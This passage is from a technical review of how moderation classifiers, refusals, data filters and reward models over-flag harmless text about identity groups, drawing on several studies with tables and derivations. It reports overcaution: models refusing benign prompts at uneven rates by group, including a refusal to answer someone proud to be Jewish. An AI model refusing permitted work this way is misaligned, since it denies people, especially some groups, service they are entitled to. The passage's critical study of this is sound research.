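Independence is a strong assumption, because passages of one story share characters, subject and style. The average number of wrong flags per 20 passages stays at 0.4 and 1.2 whatever the correlation, but the flags may fall on fewer stories. At the extreme, where a filter flags either every passage of a story or none, the chances of interruption are just 2% and 6%. (If errors instead avoided each other, so that no story had two until every story had one, they would be 40% and 100%.)

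More realistically, the error rate varies between stories. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 42% of passages in one story out of ten and 2% in the rest, which again averages 6%. The chance of an interruption within 20 passages is then about 40% instead of 71%. But the stories with the 42% rate have practically no chance of being finished, however often the user tries again. With independent errors, three attempts would give any story a 64% chance of being finished at least once. Correlation therefore lowers the total number of interrupted stories but concentrates the interruptions on particular subjects and the people who write about them.

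*PGuard* offers some evidence that risk scores are correlated within a single response. On the S-Eval test set, more than 95% of the responses flagged by one version of the guard kept a risk score above 0.5 for at least 20 tokens in a row. Treating each new score as an independent chance of error would therefore be wrong. However, the figure covers all flagged responses, and high scores may not last as long in those flagged by mistake.

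The invented rates of 2% and 6% are in a realistic range. *PGuard* also compares how often current guards block responses from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that it treats as benign. The rates range from 1.4% for WildGuard to 10.4% for PolyGuard. On Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, most guards block well under 1%. Some WildChat responses may break a policy, and the comparison does not separate the responses by group.

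### Whose stories the filters remove

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured wrong flags by group, with creative writing in mind. They define speech suppression for a group $i$ as a ratio of false positive rates:

$$\text{suppression}_i=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}_i}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The denominator is the rate for the whole data set, including texts that mention no group. A value of 2 means a service wrongly flags acceptable texts about the group twice as often as acceptable texts overall. For services that return scores, the ratio uses the median score of acceptable texts instead of the rate, and each text's score is its highest across all categories.

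The nine groups are men, women, people with disabilities, and white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight and LGBT people. The five services are Perspective, Google's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and Claude, a general model used with Anthropic's own moderation prompt.

The short-form data consist of 543,859 comments, tweets, forum posts and template sentences. The 23,722 long-form texts combine OpenAI's moderation test set with summaries of films and television episodes. The summaries are labelled by age rating instead of by hand, so a film's summary counts as acceptable if the film is rated PG-13 or milder. These summaries stand in for machine-written stories, but people wrote them for Wikipedia and similar sites.

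The table gives the suppression ratios for the three services that return a yes-or-no flag.

| Group | OpenAI, short | OpenAI, long | Llama Guard, short | Llama Guard, long | Claude, short | Claude, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.59 | 5.05 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| Women | 1.65 | 2.95 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| White | 2.04 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 0.48 | 1.97 | 1.09 |
| Non-white | 1.35 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
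| Christian | 1.23 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Non-Christian | 2.19 | 4.35 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| Straight | 1.01 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| LGBT | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.28 |

Texts connected with non-Christian religions are the most consistently over-flagged. Their odds of being wrongly flagged are about 3 times as high for OpenAI, 4 times for Claude and 5 times for Llama Guard, in a regression that also accounts for length, slurs, data type and the other groups. Among those other groups, marginalized people are not always the most affected. White people have some of the highest ratios on short texts, and men have the highest for two services on long ones.

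The mix of sources probably explains much of the figure for men. Nearly half of the long texts about men (384 of 784) come from OpenAI's test set, compared with 13% of those about women. The published counts imply that OpenAI's service wrongly flags about 14% of acceptable texts in that set, compared with 3% of the long texts overall. The word list used to identify texts about men in that set also includes several obscenities. No group's ratio for OpenAI exceeds 1.64 on film plots alone.

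A ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying false positive rate. OpenAI's ratio of 5.05 for men means it wrongly flagged about 16% of the acceptable long texts about them. Proebsting and colleagues give an overall false positive rate of 0.6 for Claude on short texts. That can't be right, because Claude's ratio of 1.97 for white people would then put the rate for texts about them above 100%. The paper's counts imply rates of roughly 31% overall and 61% for texts about white people.

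The score-based results for Google and Perspective are even harder to interpret as rates of blocked text, because they compare median scores, while a filter blocks only the few texts that score highest. Perspective looks best, with no ratio above 1.58, and Google's highest ratio is 3.58, for long texts about non-Christian religions. But OpenAI's service returns both scores and flags, and the two give different results. For long texts about LGBT people, its median score is a quarter of the overall median, yet it flags them 1.64 times as often.

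To find out why the services flagged acceptable texts, Proebsting and colleagues read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring texts per service from each of the two collections. In the short texts, the most common theme was politics, which appeared in 25 to 42 of the 50 for every service except Perspective. In the long texts, it was violence, mostly from film and television plots, except for Llama Guard, where 34 of the 50 texts fitted none of the themes. One of Perspective's high-scoring texts summarized an episode of the children's cartoon *Peppa Pig* in which the piglets dress up as their parents.

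Services that report categories also tend to flag different groups for different reasons. They flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about gay and straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful. Some of these texts may well discuss self-harm or hatred in an acceptable way, so the pattern probably reflects both associations with a group's name and differences in what the texts are about. Google's topic categories for health and religion may again explain the pattern in its flags.

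The template sentences separate the effect of a group's name from that of the subject matter. On these sentences, OpenAI's flags show practically no suppression for seven of the nine groups, and Proebsting and colleagues note that OpenAI trained its service on templates of this kind. The ratio for LGBT terms is still 3.59, but it rests on 79 wrong flags among some 7,500 harmless sentences, or about 1%. Claude wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless sentences with terms for white people, a ratio of 5.15. So names alone cause some wrong flags, but not all of the larger ratios on natural text can be attributed to the shortcut.

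In the regression, every service except Llama Guard wrongly flagged longer texts more often. Film and television material was wrongly flagged less often than online comments. A developer building a storytelling product therefore can't rely on an error rate from comment moderation, which could be too high or too low.

### When the generator itself refuses

A language model can also refuse a request before any filter scores an output. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals may depend on which group a request names.

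In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested this with 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for a joke that mocks a group. They filled in each template once for each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among nationalities, the models refused requests about Mexicans most often and requests about Americans, Canadians and French people least often. They also refused requests about Jews and Muslims more often than requests about Taoists. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, but not GPT-4o, refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men and women.

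The models should have refused every one of these prompts, so the uneven refusal rates mean that they protect some groups less, mostly the larger or more favored ones. When a prompt combined groups, the effects did not simply add up. The refusal rate for "Mexican men", for example, was between the rates for Mexicans and for men, while adding a transgender identity to a less-refused nationality or religion often raised the rate considerably.

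Khorramrouz and Levy ran Gemini with its output filter off and with the filter set to block only content with a high probability of harm. The overall mix of refusals, partial refusals and full answers hardly changed. The unevenness between groups was present with the filter off, so most of it must come from the model. The filter may still add to it, because in every category of group, the test statistic for differences between groups was at least 1.9 times as high with the filter on. They ran each configuration only once, so this is weak evidence at most.

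Uneven refusal of harmless prompts is closer to the shortcut. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% of benign prompts overall. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, saying that a response might seem discriminatory. However, these prompts differ in more than the group they mention, and many are statements that don't ask for anything, which may also make a model more likely to refuse.

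A refusal and a blocked output can look the same to a user. Comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) complained that moderation kept them from writing their own material, and one said a model would not write dark jokes because it seemed to treat the request as a suicide risk. Such complaints do not show which part of the system was responsible.

Developers can inspect and adjust an external filter more directly than a model's refusals. The filter gives a fixed text a score that an auditor can inspect, and the operator can move the threshold or switch the filter off. A refusal comes from the generator's own training and has no threshold to move, so changing it takes new instructions or further training. Testers can check a filter by swapping the name in a finished text, but for a generator they have to swap it in the request and collect enough answers to average out chance.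 If a system has both, a model that refuses 10% of harmless requests, followed by a filter that blocks 6% of the harmless answers, delivers answers to about 85% of those requests.

### When a strict filter is worth its false positives

The argument for strict filtering is that missed abuse hurts the same groups as wrongful blocking. If a filter lets through a hateful joke about Muslims, it hurts the same group whose harmless stories it sometimes blocks. Proebsting and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to err on the side of caution. Their benchmark deliberately doesn't measure missed abuse, so a service could score well on it while letting every threat and insult through.

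The shortcut also has a benefit, because it catches more of the harmful texts that name the group. Suppose that without the shortcut, the hypothetical filter would have the same error rates for texts that name the group as for other texts. For texts that name the group, the shortcut then raises the false positive rate from 3% to 12% and lowers the miss rate from 20% to 10%.

Hu's expected cost, introduced in the first section, can weigh these against each other. With $\pi$ as the share of harmful texts among those that name the group, and $\lambda$ as how many times worse a miss is than a false positive, the stricter option is cheaper if

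$$\lambda>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{rise in FPR}}{\text{fall in Miss}}.$$

| Harmful share $\pi$ | A miss must be worse than a false positive by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 29.7% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 89 |
| 0.3% | 299 |

The highest and lowest shares come from Al Hasan and Biswas. On the harmful prompts in the OR-Bench benchmark, 29.7% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers were harmful, compared with 0.3% of Llama-3-8B's. Those answers cover many kinds of harm besides abuse of groups, so the two rows only indicate how widely $\pi$ can vary. Even a crude filter is easy to justify behind a generator that often complies with harmful requests, but if the generator nearly always refuses them, the same filter blocks harmless text while catching very little harmful text. It catches even less in ordinary use, where few users ask for abuse.

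The same choice arises with real systems. On Hu's test sets, Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged more harmless texts than GPT-4.1 mini but missed fewer harmful ones. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, Gemma is the better choice only when more than about 11% of texts are harmful.

The formula doesn't determine $\lambda$, and one value may not suit everyone in a group. A person who has been the target of threats may accept many blocked stories to avoid one more threat, while a novelist from the same group may not. The right value also depends on the setting, because abuse that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it has fewer victims than abuse that the user can post a thousand times.

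A high refusal rate is also poor evidence of safety. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of refusing benign prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.7% of benign OR-Bench prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. On ToxiGen, it did worst on prompts about mental disability, giving harmful answers to 9% of the toxic ones. The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't rule out a trade-off between the two rates when a developer adjusts a single model.

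A second check can reduce how often a strict classifier blocks responses unnecessarily. In one experiment, *PGuard* passed only flagged responses to a slower guard that reasons before deciding. The first guard flagged 0.215% of Alpaca responses, and after the second check the system blocked 0.056%, about a quarter as many. The second guard can't catch anything the first one misses, so the first needs a low threshold for flagging.

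A second guard helps with harmless text about a group only if it does not share the first guard's shortcut. A guard from a different family may help, but guards with different policies, like those that Stranisci and colleagues compared, can still react to the same names. An operator would have to run swap tests on the pair together.

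## What happens when the classifier selects training data or steers generation

A developer can use the classifier to choose the generator's training text or to adjust its word choices while it writes. The classifier's errors then affect what the generator can write and is likely to write, whereas an output filter leaves the generator unchanged.

Suppose a developer runs the invented filter over a training collection. Of the 1,250 texts that name the group, it removes 225 of the 250 harmful ones and 120 of the 1,000 harmless ones. The generator is then trained on 12% fewer harmless mentions of the group, but 97% of the remaining mentions are harmless, up from 80%. How much the loss of harmless text matters depends on its size, and a low threshold can make it large.

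### What a word list removed from C4

C4, the web collection that Welbl and colleagues filtered, had already gone through a cruder filter, which deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, including "sex", "porn" and some slurs. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter. The filter had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because long pages are more likely to contain a listed word. When they sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics.

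Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample of deleted pages, most were the kind the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

The list also seemed to remove 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. This comparison is shaky because it relies on a dialect classifier built for tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check C4 pages that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the pages without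 these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. Some of the 42% may therefore be keyword spam. The same problem weakens another of the paper's findings, that 13 of 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters favor white mainstream English.

Dodge and colleagues did not train a model on either version of C4, so their figures show what was removed but not how the removal would affect a model trained on the data.

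### Perplexity

The usual way to measure that difference is perplexity, which describes how badly a language model predicts an existing text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every actual token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. If perplexity doubles, the actual tokens have become half as probable on (geometric) average. The quantity inside the large brackets is the loss, which some researchers report instead. A rise of 0.1 in the loss means a rise of about 10.5% in perplexity.

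### Steering GPT-2 away from toxicity

Research on this side effect began with *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, an early language model from OpenAI.

| Method | How it reduces toxicity |
|---|---|
| Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) | Trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic comments, so that it forgets toxic language |
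| Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) | Shifts GPT-2's internal state at each step toward lower predicted toxicity |
| GeDi | Combines GPT-2's probabilities for the next token with those of a second, smaller language model |
| Filtering | Generates ten continuations and returns the one with the lowest toxicity score |

All four methods learn what counts as toxic from Civil Comments, where comments that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic more than three times as often as comments overall. DAPT therefore trains on relatively few mentions of such groups, while the other methods rely on a scorer that may treat the mention itself as evidence of toxicity.

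In a simplified version of GeDi, a scorer estimates the chance that the text stays non-toxic if a given word comes next. The method raises that chance to a power $\omega$, which sets the strength, multiplies it by the word's original probability, and rescales the results for all candidate words to add up to 1. Suppose "gay" has a 1% chance of coming next, and the scorer puts the chance of staying non-toxic at 0.4 with that word and 0.95 with any other. The word's probability falls to 0.77% at $\omega=0.3$, 0.42% at $\omega=1$, and less than one in ten trillion at $\omega=30$. The penalty grows exponentially with the strength, so a moderate bias in the scorer can almost eliminate a word. GeDi's default strength is 30, but Xu and colleagues used 0.3 in their main comparison because the default made perplexities nearly infinite.

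They measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English, on versions of the same tweets in African American English, and on 1,000 tweets containing one of 26 identity words, such as "gay", "latina" or "muslim". With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets, making the average token about half as probable, and by a factor of 4.3 on the tweets with identity words, making it less than a quarter as probable.

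Xu and colleagues found that the gap in GPT-2's perplexity between African American English tweets and their white-aligned counterparts widened as detoxification got stronger. Perplexity was about 3 times as high on the African American English tweets before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest GeDi setting. They report the same trend for identity mentions.

The dialect comparison is better controlled because each pair of tweets has the same content. The tweets with identity words probably also differ from the others in topic, so some of the difference between 2.1 and 4.3 could be a reaction to heated subjects. There was no comparison set with words like "straight" or "Christian". But Xu and colleagues had used Perspective to discard toxic tweets. If Perspective has the same shortcut, it would also have discarded harmless tweets of the kind that detoxification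 hurts most, and the true gap would be larger.

Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2. The prompts were the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of the annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and they rated every method except DAPT as less fluent. Quality dropped further on prompts in African American English. None of the prompts were chosen for identity words, so perplexity is the only evidence of damage on text that contains those words.

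### Filtering the training data of a larger model

Welbl and colleagues measured how much removing text before training worsened a model's performance. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and three more on the versions they had filtered with Perspective. The table shows each model's loss on held-out pages with low and high toxicity scores, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model uses long-range context in a passage.

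| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Loss, pages scoring below 0.1 | Loss, pages scoring 0.5 or more | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |

The two milder filters hardly changed the loss on low-scoring pages. The model trained with the strictest filter did about as well overall as a model less than a third its size trained without filtering.

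Welbl and colleagues compared each filtered model with the unfiltered one on the same sentences to see which groups' text became harder to predict. This controls for text about some groups being harder to predict to begin with. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering raised the loss more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group. In tweets, filtering raised the loss more for African American English, which already had the higher loss (5.53 against 4.77).

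These sentences came from Wikipedia's own categories and don't necessarily contain an identity term, so the results reflect more than the identity-term shortcut. They may also overstate the effect of ordinary filtering, because the thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for moderation, and any work Jigsaw did to reduce bias focused on high scores. But the comparison also understates the harm from filtering, because even the "unfiltered" model was trained on a collection already filtered with the word list.

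### The flags that remain after detoxification

Detoxifying a generator also makes the toxicity score less reliable. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of the generator's outputs, 95 of them toxic and 5 harmless. If detoxification eliminates 93 of the toxic outputs and none of the harmless ones, the same classifier is wrong about 5 of the 7 outputs it still flags.

Welbl and colleagues found this pattern when people rated continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives. One praised a city as a destination for a gay and lesbian weekend break (0.80), and another described a refreshing beer with a hint of fennel pollen (0.90), so identity terms were not the only cause. High scores had also become rare, with only three rated samples above 0.75 when all three methods were combined.

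The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's outputs and in 4.1% of those flagged for scoring above 0.5. For the model trained with the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged outputs. The share for "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. A word's share of the flags goes up when other flagged text disappears, so the rise doesn't mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more. One of the researchers read 50 of the continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. Still, a developer who tightened the filter further to lower the score would increasingly be removing harmless mentions.

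### Does higher perplexity mean harm to users?

Xu and colleagues argue that detoxified models are poor at understanding text by and about minorities, and that people may hide their identity or change how they write to get good service. The perplexity results support part of this argument. A model generates words from the same probabilities used to calculate perplexity, so one that assigns lower probability to harmless tweets about Muslims will write similar sentences less often.

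Perplexity can exaggerate how much less often a steered model mentions identity groups. Under PPLM, each token in the identity tweets lost on average about half its probability relative to the white-aligned tweets. Over 20 tokens, that makes a particular sentence about 1.7 million times less likely, but the model may well express the same idea in other words. Because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, it also doesn't show whether the identity term became improbable or the model just got worse at predicting hashtags and slang. Comparing the probabilities of "gay" and "straight" in the same sentence would distinguish these explanations.

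A model can assign a tweet low probability and still answer a question about it correctly, so higher loss doesn't necessarily mean worse understanding. Crowdworkers did rate continuations worse for dialect, but Welbl and colleagues saw little change on general web prompts. Raters called 98% of the unfiltered model's text comprehensible and 97% of the text from the model with the strictest training filter, despite that model's much higher loss. Both experiments used language models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and that training could repair some of the damage or add to it.

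A small change in perplexity, meanwhile, is no proof that a method is harmless. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that redraws until it accepts a text. If it accepts every text $x$ with a probability $c(x)$ of at least $\epsilon$, then the probability of ending up with $x$ is

$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}\ \ge\ \epsilon\,p(x),$$

because $Z$, the average acceptance probability, is at most 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by the text's length shows that the loss per token rises by at most $\ln(1/\epsilon)/n$. Imagine a filter that accepts stories about two mothers only once in a hundred million times and accepts everything else. For a story of 500 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.037 and perplexity by less than 4%. Users would practically never see such a story, yet a perplexity test would find almost nothing wrong.

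A model can also harm a group in more than one way, such as by predicting its slang poorly or by showing bias against it. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang and tested models trained on 25 text collections. The models that predicted the slang better tended to show more bias on a test of anti-LGBTQ stereotypes (a correlation of −0.34 between prediction error and bias, though the margin of error includes zero). This is probably because collections with more text about queer people also contain more hostile text about them. When Veloso and colleagues trained a model further on the harmless examples, it predicted the slang better and showed less bias.

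Filtering can help a group even if it leaves less text about that group. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this with very small models whose training text was 3.39% toxic or hateful sentences. Removing those sentences reduced measured bias and slightly hurt performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the improvement came from removing toxic text rather than from having less text. In a third version, a language model rewrote the toxic sentences while keeping their meaning. Performance rose slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little.

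The evidence of harm to users is good where people have rated the output, as they have for dialect, but incomplete for identity terms. Researchers could settle the question by comparing how models trained with and without the filter answer ordinary requests that differ only in the group they name.

### Larger models and finer filters

None of the newer studies here repeats the 2021 identity measurements on a large current model, so judging whether the harm persists requires some inference. Most toxicity filters remove far less than the strictest one in the 2021 experiment. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three toxicity classifiers over web text, and each removed fewer than 1% of the sentences naming people from any of the four groups they compared. Filters for text quality removed between 11% and 45%. A loss of 1% is unlikely to affect how well a large model writes about a group, unless it is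 concentrated on a rare term or a particular subject. Much of what the filters remove may still be worth keeping. The two annotators in a study by Stranisci and colleagues would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text, although that sample overrepresented disputed cases.

Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents could reduce the waste. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving related knowledge such as biology. Their classifier labels each token using the text on both sides of it. In one version, flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces them in the input.

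The experiments varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million parameters. When both methods worsened medical prediction equally, token filtering harmed biology prediction less than document filtering did. The effect on medical prediction also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, hiding the tokens worsened prediction of medical text as much as a roughly 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, while removing documents was equivalent to a cut of about 30-fold.

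If a toxicity filter removed nearly all text about a group, larger models would presumably fall further behind in the same way. But Rathi and Radford found that when a filter removed only some of the useful text, larger models could learn much of what they needed from the rest, though the strictest filters still hurt them. Filtering out harmless mentions of a group is closer to this second case, which suggests that a mild toxicity filter hurts larger models less.

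Toxicity is harder to filter than medicine, however. Medicine has its own vocabulary, but Rathi and Radford point out that the words in toxic text also occur in harmless text. This overlap matters for the identity-term shortcut. For example, a page of 1,000 tokens about a gay choir might contain three harmless uses of "gay" and one abusive reader comment of 50 tokens. A document filter that reacts to the comment discards the whole page, while an accurate token filter removes only the comment and keeps all three harmless uses.

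A token filter with the shortcut would remove the abusive comment and also the word "gay" elsewhere on the page. The generator would learn to write about the choir's concerts and singers but get no practice in saying that the singers are gay. The filter could remove the word even from a page without the abusive comment, though a document filter might have kept that page whole because three words barely affect its overall score. Finer filtering therefore preserves harmless text only if the classifier can tell a hostile use of a group's name from a neutral one. A developer can check this before training by comparing how often the filter masks the group's name and how often it masks other words on a sample of benign pages.

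## What happens when the classifier supplies the reward

When a classifier's score becomes a reward, even score differences that a filter would ignore affect training. For example, the classifier described at the end of the measurement section scores harmless texts 0.2 higher if they name a group. If the reward is the negative of that score, a harmless answer that names a group gets a reward 0.2 lower than one that doesn't.

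### How a small penalty becomes a large loss

A generator trained only to raise its reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probability that the starting model gives an answer $y$ to some prompt, $\pi(y)$ for the trained model's probability, and $r(y)$ for the reward. Training then tries to maximize

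$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of drift that is zero if the model hasn't changed and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ determines how heavily drift is penalized.

To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

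where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$, and putting that into $J$ leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The remaining sum is again a KL divergence, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$.

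It follows that a difference in reward between two answers multiplies their odds by $e$ to the power of that difference divided by $\beta$. With a penalty of 0.2 and $\beta=0.1$, the odds of naming the group shrink by a factor of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. If 30% of the starting model's answers named the group, about 5.5% of the optimal model's answers do. The loss depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Odds of naming the group multiplied by | Share of answers that name it |
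|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 30% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 5.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.8% |

The inverse, $1/\beta$, has the same role as the strength $\omega$ in the last section's simplified version of GeDi. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is non-toxic, then in the optimum that probability is raised to the power $1/\beta$. GeDi applies its exponent word by word while the model writes, whereas reward training builds the result into the model.

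A user's request can offset the penalty on an identity term only if the reward also depends on following requests. If a user asks for a story about two mothers, and 95% of the starting model's stories include them, a penalty of 0.2 at $\beta=0.1$ lowers that share to 72%. If a second reward model adds 0.3 for stories that do what the user asked, stories with the two mothers get a net 0.1 more reward than stories without them, and the share rises to 98%.

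The extra sensitivity comes from using the score itself as the reward. In the experiment with Alibaba's guard in the first section, the reward was 1 for "safe" and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the starting model's answers name the group, and the guard wrongly flags 12% of those and 3% of the rest, like the invented filter. At $\beta=0.1$, a flagged answer keeps only about 1/22,000 of its relative weight, so flagged answers almost disappear. The share that names the group falls from 50% to 47.6%, the same as when a filter resamples flagged answers. But the formula treats each answer separately, whereas training a neural network away from the flagged 12% may also make similar, unflagged answers less likely.

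Real training stops well short of the optimum, and some methods magnify small differences in reward along the way. One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the generator write a batch of answers to the same prompt, then subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses batches of 16. If 4 of the 16 answers name a group, the answers otherwise deserve the same reward, and the classifier penalizes those 4 by 0.2, they end up at about −1.7 and the other 12 at about +0.6. A penalty of 0.02 gives almost the same numbers.

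Usually the answers also differ in quality, and then the effect of the classifier's penalty depends on its size relative to the spread of rewards within the batch. An auditor who reports a gap of 0.2 should therefore also report how much rewards vary among answers to one prompt. The drift penalty may offer little protection. Demir and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. The formula's optimum at that value would be extreme, so ending training after 1,000 steps did most to limit how far their generator drifted.

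### What ten reward models score lowest

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied how ten open reward models score individual words. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. Nine were among the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the best 2-billion-parameter model. The researchers scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" rather than sampling answers. A Llama-based model has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a Gemma-based one has about 256,000.

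The paper's main text compares two small models from the same developer. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder". Its 22 lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs or words about murder and rape, but they also included "blacks". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and fragments of computer code lowest. Its lowest-scoring tokens also included "homosexual" and "homosexuals", and "homosexuals" scored below "jihadists" and second-lowest in the vocabulary. Both terms were about 2.8 standard deviations below the average token for their model.

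Some of this may be a reaction to the form of the word, since the plural nouns "blacks" and "homosexuals" are dated and often hostile, unlike "Black people" or "gay people". The Gemma-based model also gave "pathologist" the same score as "blacks", so a very low score doesn't always have an obvious meaning.

A second test used a better term and compared the models with people. On the website EloEverything, volunteers see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices from 12,515 users, covering some 7,500 items. The researchers then had the reward models score the same items as answers to a slightly different question, which asked for the greatest "thing, person, or concept". The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average, lower than roughly seven eighths of the list.

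That is one of the largest gaps in the comparison, but "Human sexual activity" also fell from 45th to 5,913th and "Electronics" from 78th to 3,966th. The models agreed only moderately with the volunteers overall (average rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of 0.29) and hardly at all on the volunteers' bottom 100 items (0.08). Most models ranked the Holocaust, which the volunteers put last, substantially higher. A low rank for a single item could therefore be partly noise, but noise alone can't easily explain an average rank of 6,591st across ten models.

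In the third test, the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens, using only the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they used an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time to lower the score. For the "greatest thing" question, the lowest-scoring two-token answer it found was a fragment of code followed by "Jews". For "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?", it was a different fragment followed by the same word.

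### Avoidance or dislike?

If a reward model had learned that a group is bad, its name should score low as the greatest thing and high as the worst. Words with negative sentiment generally behave that way. On the "worst thing" question, the highest-scoring answers that the search found contained "regret" and "despair". To separate the two effects, write a word's scores as

$$r_{\text{greatest}}=a+s,\qquad r_{\text{worst}}=a-s,$$

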